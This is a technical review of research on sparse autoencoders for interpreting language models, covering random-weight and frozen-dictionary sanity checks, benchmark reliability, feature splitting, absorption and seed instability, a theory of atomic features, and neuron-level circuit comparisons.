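In an early control from 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which destroys any structure the model learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. They found many features that were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them.

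A later study of larger models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was less reassuring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both trained and random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a further control, where a token got a new random vector each time it occurred, so its occurrences had nothing in common.

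The two studies are compatible. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in small models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They then measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$ in the top-activating examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise, so the features there stayed close to being active on a single token, as in the 2023 control.

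Single-token features are easy to label, which helps explain the high scores. Even a random network preserves some of its input's structure, because every occurrence of "nature" starts as the same vector. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

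A model with random weights predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so even features that score well have no useful predictions to contribute to.

### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three variants:

- In the frozen decoder variant, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values. Training can still adjust the encoder.
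- In the frozen encoder variant, the encoder vectors stay random. Training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder variant, the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The third variant tests whether ordinary training produces SAEs that reconstruct activations well by making only small adjustments to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspected this because, after 5% of one training run, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most decoder vectors had barely changed direction.

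The tests used SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One test, sparse probing, selects the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then measures how accurately that feature alone classifies new texts, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

The causal test, RAVEL, is a form of feature patching. The experimenter uses a trained mask to choose which feature activations on "Paris" to replace with those from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The cause score measures how well the patch changes the intended fact, and the isolation score measures how well it leaves other facts unchanged. The overall score is their average.

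The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a comparison across sparsity levels, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. Their sparse probing scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.07.

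The dictionary has 73,728 features, which helps explain the small probing gaps. If a random feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating two kinds of text fairly well, about 74 would do so, and the test needs only one.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single variant in the table matches the trained SAE on both.

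The RAVEL scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5, the overall score of an edit that changes nothing (a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1). The frozen decoder's gain over this baseline was only about a third to a half of the trained SAE's. In the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, so a variant could come close to them there with little or no gain over the baseline.

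Across all layers and designs, full training gave significantly better editing scores in 20 of 30 comparisons. Six of the ten exceptions were comparisons with the soft-frozen decoder. Against the variants with a fully frozen part, full training was significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons.

### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs at editing therefore depends on the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. With a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$, a decoder vector can be

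$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$, so the vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that the model uses. In the 2,304 dimensions of this residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any decoder vector being able to align fully with a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a vector doesn't need to align fully to be useful for editing. When they tightened the limit, the RAVEL score fell:

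| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest learned part | RAVEL |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.562 |

Even at 0.95, the learned part can be about 15 times as large as the typical similarity between random directions. The steady decline suggests that the learned part matters for editing, although a small amount of learning has a large effect.

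The other variants also learn something about the model, because each freezes only the encoder or the decoder and trains the other. In the frozen-decoder version shown in the first table, the random vectors even come from a distribution that matches the spread of the model's real activations.

### Fully random dictionaries

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a dictionary with random weights and a single threshold for all features, set so that it had as many active features per token as a trained GemmaScope SAE. A second control kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder vectors, so that each feature had another feature's output direction.

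| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | All random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins any edit but doesn't affect probing or interpretability scores, because those scores depend only on the feature activations. RAVEL scores also depend on the decoder, and both controls score far lower than the trained SAE. They score below 0.5, probably because their poor reconstructions also disrupt the facts that should stay the same.

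This is the best reply to the claim that a random dictionary could pass the causal tests. It doesn't answer the objection based on the frozen variants, because training adapts the trainable half of those SAEs to the random half. A good RAVEL score can show that the encoder and decoder work together, but it doesn't require each decoder vector to match a direction the model uses.

Random weights can score higher than trained ones on some causal measures. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used attribution to count the features with an estimated effect above a fixed threshold. The trained SAE had 328. A random decoder lowered the count to 225 and a shuffled decoder lowered it to 170, but a random encoder raised it to 3,040. The random encoder activated nearly all of the roughly 16,000 features, and each then added a trained decoder vector to the model's activations.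 A high count is therefore poor evidence for a dictionary by itself, and the features also need to affect the right predictions.

### The reliability of the benchmarks

A test can separate trained dictionaries from random ones and still rank the trained ones poorly. Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, and recommends against using two of them.

In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains a classifier for each of several professions, ablates the features that matter most to one classifier, and checks whether the others still work. In spurious correlation removal, the researcher starts with a classifier trained on data where, for example, profession and gender always coincide, then ablates features related to gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. The random and shuffled dictionaries scored near zero on both tests,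 as they should. But when Chanin ablated 500 features at a time, the SAEs' scores fell with more training.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that each SAE's true quality could be calculated. With ten features ablated, scores on the profession test had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. On the bias test, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary. Sparse probing did better, but on one version of it almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a larger version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five.

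Chanin couldn't check RAVEL in this way because it needs a real language model. Its scores are repeatable, though. Five evaluations of one SAE averaged 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Training a new SAE adds much more variation. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation across three fully trained SAEs was 0.049, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 is too small to show that it performs better.

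*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries for steering an astronomy model. All of them steered it better than a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than a difference-in-means direction. Retraining with only a different random seed shifted the result by up to 18.4 percentage points.

### Toy models with known features

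With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, both SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 9% of the features and JumpReLU 7%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well even when most of its directions are wrong.

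The recovered features were almost all among the most common. In this setup, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so the result is less discouraging for frequent features than for rare ones. TopK SAEs recovered far more features than the other designs. The researchers think this advantage is specific to the artificial data, because frozen TopK variants remained competitive on a real model.

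A learned feature can have the right direction and still be active at the wrong times. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues to pass 32 features through eight dimensions. The network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 entries on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 true features to the entry with the closest decoder vector.

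To test a match, Bal presented one true feature alone, ablated the matching SAE entry and calculated

$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the target feature's output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

Specificity is the fall in the target divided by the average change in the others, so a fall of 0.6 and an average change of 0.004 give 150. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the target and the others about equally. The median specificity was 169 for a good SAE with four active entries at a time, and zero for a deliberately worse one with 13.

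In the worse SAE, 17 of the 22 matching entries were never active when their true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. Bal calls such matches causally inert, and writes in the abstract that up to 77% of features passing the usual standard, a cosine similarity of 0.90, are inert. The 77% is 17 out of 22, but only one of those 17 passed the standard.

### Perfect matches that are never active

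The good SAE also had two inert matches, both with similarities above 0.999. When Bal repeated the experiment, such matches came from pairs of true features that point in opposite directions, one of the arrangements Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks.

Suppose one true feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0), and an SAE entry has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder vector. When the first feature is present, the entry's activation is 1. When the second is present, the encoder gives −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the similarity, so the entry counts as a perfect match for both features, although it is active for only one.

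Steering can still produce the second feature. Clamping the entry to −1 adds (−1, 0), which is that feature's direction. In one such pair, ablation had no effect, but steering in the negative direction had a specificity of 310. An entry can therefore fail an ablation test and pass a steering test, though only with a negative clamp.

In these cases, the SAE may still have represented the second feature through another active entry with a slightly lower similarity, because Bal kept only the closest entry for each true feature.

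Bal then retrained everything with fixed seeds and a fixed order of calculation, so that repeated runs on the same system would give identical results:

| | Good SAE | Worse SAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| True features matched at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Inert among these | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

The good SAE again had two inert matches. After retraining, the worse SAE matched 82% of the true features at this standard, and its median specificity rose from zero to 68. In the earlier experiments, SAEs with 13 active entries had matched only about 11%. On Windows, tiny rounding differences changed which entries were active, so one more match passed the standard and was inert. A perfect match can be inert, but the 77% describes one training run and isn't a general failure rate.

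A test on GPT-2 Small is consistent with this but too small to establish a rate. Only seven of the 83 concepts had a matching feature, even at a lower standard of 0.5, and one of those seven features was inert.

### From benchmark scores to causal roles

Critics are still most troubled by the comparison with the soft-frozen decoder. Interpretability and editing scores alone give no reason to prefer a fully trained SAE, even though the soft-frozen decoder's vectors can't fully align with the model's own directions. The toy results suggest that ordinary training can miss those directions too. If so, good labels and successful edits can't establish that an SAE has found the units the model uses.

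But similar scores don't show that trained features lack a causal role. If ablating a trained feature lowers a token's logit by 2, that is still a causal effect, even if ablating a feature from a frozen dictionary has an equally large effect. Both features may overlap with a direction the model uses. The frozen dictionary result weakens the claim that the trained feature is one of the model's own units.

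Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion. In February 2026, they wrote in their abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract, in the ICML 2026 listing for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, says instead that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

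Testing a causal role requires checking individual features on the predictions they should affect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features this way, using TopK SAEs in four layers of two Pythia models. For each feature, the researchers found the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature was active, and kept the 150 features with the strongest association in each layer. They then ablated each feature on new text. A feature passed if ablating it raised the loss on its associated token, and raised it significantly more there than elsewhere.

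Of 405 features with a usable control, 45% passed the test, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The rate ranged from 24% to 58% across layers. A strong association is therefore a useful guide to a feature's effect, but more than half of even the strongest associations lacked causal support. Some of the features that failed may have effects too small for the test to detect, or may affect a different token.

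The controls came from the same trained dictionaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether a frozen SAE would do as well. Repeating it with a frozen decoder would test whether the learned directions make the effects more specific, which benchmark averages can't show.

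## How concepts divide as dictionaries grow

Many features change when a larger dictionary is trained on the same model. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million dictionary. If features are units that the model itself uses, the larger dictionary should instead contain the smaller one's features, plus some rarer ones.

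This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already seen it in their one-layer model, where a larger dictionary split a base64 feature into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that did not split off from a feature in a smaller dictionary. The 4-million-feature and 34-million-feature dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near their San Francisco features, but none of the closest features in the 1-million-feature dictionary seem related to earthquakes.

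### Neighbourhoods

When a feature splits, the resulting features usually have decoder vectors close to the original's, as measured by cosine similarity. More generally, features with similar decoder vectors tend to have related meanings. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County are further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

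Templeton and colleagues found several clusters of features around an immunology feature, including one about people with weakened immune systems. Moving away from that cluster in one direction, the features cover specific diseases, then immune responses, then organ systems. In another direction, they cover antibodies and techniques such as vaccination. Features for legal and social immunity form a cluster well apart from the rest, despite sharing a word with medical immunity.

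If two unit-length decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units of one feature also moves the residual stream 6 units along the other's direction. Steering with the Alcatraz feature may therefore have some of the same effects as steering with the nearby bridge feature.

### Coverage

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

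The search for a concept's feature used a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description was mainly about the concept. This search could miss a concept's feature if it ranked below the top five or had a poor description.

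How often a concept occurs largely determines whether it gets a feature. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every category, larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A dictionary with $N$ features that are ever active has about an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in $N$ tokens. The largest dictionary has about 12 million such features, so it has about an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion such features to have the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

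The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency matters because of what the model learned or because of what the SAEs were trained on.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. In that case, ablating a single feature would not isolate the city.

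### Common kinds of feature

Many features in the one-layer model represent a context, such as Arabic script or DNA. Others represent a particular token in a context, such as "the" in mathematical text. Such a feature helps predict the next token because the nouns that follow "the" in mathematics differ from those that follow it elsewhere.

Claude 3 Sonnet also has features for famous people and for countries, many of which are active on descriptions as well as names. Others track elements of code or positions in a list, whatever the items are. The list features are inactive on the first line, probably because the first line alone doesn't show that the text is a list. Some Python features are also active on Java but not on Haskell, which is less similar to Python. Templeton and colleagues found these categories by manual inspection, so the examples don't show how common each kind is.

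### Grammar across languages

A model could represent plural nouns separately in each language or use the same features across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya 23 8B, trained to support 23 languages.

Researchers trained a linear classifier for each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, to detect the concept from the activations halfway through the model. They then used attribution to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were shared across languages for the same concept. One feature was among the most influential for all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

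In Llama 3, ablating every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average performance to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Some drop was inevitable, since the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the classifiers, but comparing the two results shows that the most widely shared quarter accounts for most of the effect.

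A classifier isn't part of the model, so this experiment doesn't test next-token prediction. To test that, Brinkmann and colleagues clamped a single shared feature while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property, such as tense, and rarely changed the others. Some concepts needed more than one feature, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had less effect on the model's output text.

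### A matching feature in a second model

If a feature responds to the same concept in several languages, that suggests it reflects more than the surface of the text. Finding a matching feature in a separately trained model is evidence that the feature is not just a product of one training run. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the activations of the Arabic-script feature and those of its counterpart in their second one-layer model.

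"Towards Monosemanticity" takes no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but says that matching features in two models suggest that features "have some existence beyond individual models". Both models learned from the same data, though, and SAEs find simple features even in models with random weights. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the text, especially for something as distinctive as a script.

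### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a general feature can remain in the dictionary but stop responding to some of its cases, rather than split into parts that together cover all of them.

In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B had to name the first letter of various words. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, a feature in layer 3 appears to represent words that start with S. It is inactive on "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" is active instead.

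To find where the letter information had gone, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect words starting with S, which gave them a direction for that property. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the first-letter signal.

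The "short" feature had absorbed part of the role of the general first-letter feature. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the first-letter direction from its decoder vector, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty can be lower when a general feature stays off and a more specific feature covers its direction. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are represented by perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $h$, and the activation on the word "short" is $s + h$. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature activations. With a separate feature for each direction, both features activate at 1, so the sum is 2. A single "short" feature with decoder vector $(s+h)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same activation with the "starts with S" feature off, and the sum falls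 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four known features and an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed the same absorption, even though it had an entry for every feature.

Absorption can make an ablation test misleading. Ablating the general feature on "short" has no effect because its activation is already zero, but the model still uses the first-letter information. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent.

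Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

### Missing and composite features

A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain features that can be divided.

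Inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. A feature that improves the reconstruction supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the new feature can replace its older counterparts. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in a dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where that feature is active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

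Some features in the larger dictionary each resemble several in the smaller one. They combine the smaller dictionary's features instead of splitting them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs only one active feature per object. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although "blue square" is less basic than either of its parts.

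Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. An Albert Einstein feature broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

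The parts resembled features from an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine the features of smaller ones. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the parts left much of each feature unexplained. The study also covered only two models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

### Different seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired each feature with its closest counterpart and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

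By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The older ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs. Many features that appeared in only one run still had good labels, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features.

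These percentages count rare and common features equally. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined how much the unstable features matter to the model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs with features that reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still raised the next-token loss much more.

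The features that differ between runs therefore have relatively little effect on predictions, at least in this model. Many respond to word fragments or punctuation. The unstable features from different runs lie in much the same low-dimensional region of activation space, so they aren't random, but each run divides the region differently.

This can happen when a concept needs more than one dimension. If the model represents something as a position on a circle, any set of directions around the circle can describe it, and two runs may choose different sets. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that such concepts can also cause splitting, because the number of directions needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, 18 directions are enough to come within 10 degrees of every point on a circle,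 but a sphere needs at least 132. Splitting here would be weak evidence of how the model divides the concept.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million tokens. But in one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and only 29% did at 50 million.

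### A theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg replied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries could vary in these ways even if the model has one fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that each of the model's vectors is a sum of a few atoms from a very large set, and derive what a dictionary should learn if it is too small to hold every atom.

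Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active on a given input, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. For a dictionary of $m$ features, add up the probabilities of all the atoms after the first $m$:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Their recovery principle says that the dictionary will approximately recover every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how close the match must be. The result assumes that training comes close to the best possible reconstruction and allows the right number of active features. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so it recovers more of the list, starting with the most common atoms.

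The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the principle guarantees only the first $\sqrt{m}$ atoms. That is 100 atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 features and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more. The example also shows how the number of stable features can rise while their share falls, which would fit the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries.

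Peng and colleagues derived three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different text should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain both a general feature and the narrower ones beneath it.

The tests covered two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components shared at most 15%.

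The matches required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a fairly lenient threshold. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a composite feature could count as a match for one of its parts. When the researchers compared activations instead, 60–66% of the features still had matches in all the larger dictionaries.

For the third prediction, they used known hierarchies, such as words starting with "a" and words starting with "ab" or "as". On average, recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes. In one model, the general "a" feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at the largest sizes. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", features that mix several atoms. Applied to San Francisco, with only two landmarks, the explanation would work like this:

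| Features available | What they represent |
|---:|---|
| 1 | San Francisco in general |
| 2 | San Francisco with Alcatraz; San Francisco with the Presidio |
| 3 | San Francisco; Alcatraz; the Presidio |

On this view, the San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet lie close together because each includes the same atom for the region. Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong, so the SAEs had too few active features to represent the atoms separately. With a weaker penalty and a large enough dictionary, the general feature should return and the landmarks' decoder vectors should move apart. The first-letter features did move apart, with the median cosine similarity between them falling from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 features to 0.008 in the largest.

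The number of active features per input may matter more than dictionary size. The larger dictionaries had up to 128, compared with 32 in the smallest. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared. This fits the absorption results, since a tight limit on active features rewards combining them. The theory only limits the number of active features, whereas a sparsity penalty always rewards an SAE for using fewer, which is how absorption arose in the toy experiment even though the dictionary had enough entries.

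The tests also don't show whether the atoms have any causal role in next-token prediction. A text-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search and doesn't predict a next token. Peng and colleagues compared directions and activations but didn't ablate features to see what the model would do without them. They suggest testing the predictions on residual streams next.

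## The same tests on single neurons

An SAE's features change with its dictionary size, sparsity penalty and random seed. A model's neurons stay the same once training ends, and researchers can ablate or steer them without training an SAE or dealing with its reconstruction error. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

### The evidence against neurons

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the blind rater scored neurons far below features. When Claude judged from written labels which tokens each unit promotes, it was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% of the time for features.

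In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues randomly sampled features and looked for neurons in earlier layers with similar activations. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so most of the sampled features did not simply duplicate one of these neurons.

Neurons can still be interpretable when their correlation with a feature is low. Suppose twelve neurons each respond to a different kind of bridge, equally often and never at the same time, and one feature is active whenever any of them is. If bridges are rare in the text, the feature's correlation with each neuron is about $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. All of these units would be easy to label, but the feature would have no matching neuron by this standard.

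### Agreement circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It used the benchmark from Marks and colleagues, with phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form ("have") minus that of the wrong one ("has").

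The researchers chose the units with the highest attributions on 300 pairs of phrases and tested them on 40 others. For a circuit $C$, they calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the intact model's score. The experimenter gets $m(C)$ by setting every unit outside the circuit to its average activation, $m(\overline{C})$ by setting only the circuit's units to their averages, and $m(\varnothing)$ by setting every unit to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the four scores are 4.0 for the model, 3.8 for the circuit, 0.6 without the circuit and 0.5 with every unit averaged, faithfulness is 0.94 and completeness is 0.03.

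Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons of this kind. The first is that those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output is in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second reason is the attribution method. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs and can be inaccurate in deep models. RelP, which replaces it, holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the prompt, much as an attribution graph does, and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness (the abstract rounds this to the order of 100).

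With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but RelP closed the gap. The SAEs came from LlamaScope, whose features behaved differently from those of other SAE families in the mass ablations by Cho and colleagues, so other SAEs might have done better. Tests on two Gemma 2 models with GemmaScope SAEs supported the same conclusion. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret, as a unit.

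A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. The researchers started from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Agreement is also a simple task, because the model only has to distinguish singular from plural.

### Neurons for Texas

The next test was the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with transcoder features. To read its results, one needs to know how neurons work in Llama and most other current models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ (the gate) and $u$, and combines them:

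$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\,u$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. If $g$ is 4 and $u$ is −2, the activation is about −7.9. If $g$ is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.14. Since $a$ can be strongly positive or negative, a neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions. Researchers call these its two poles and often label them separately.

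Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, which has only two neurons, the model output the capital of another state.

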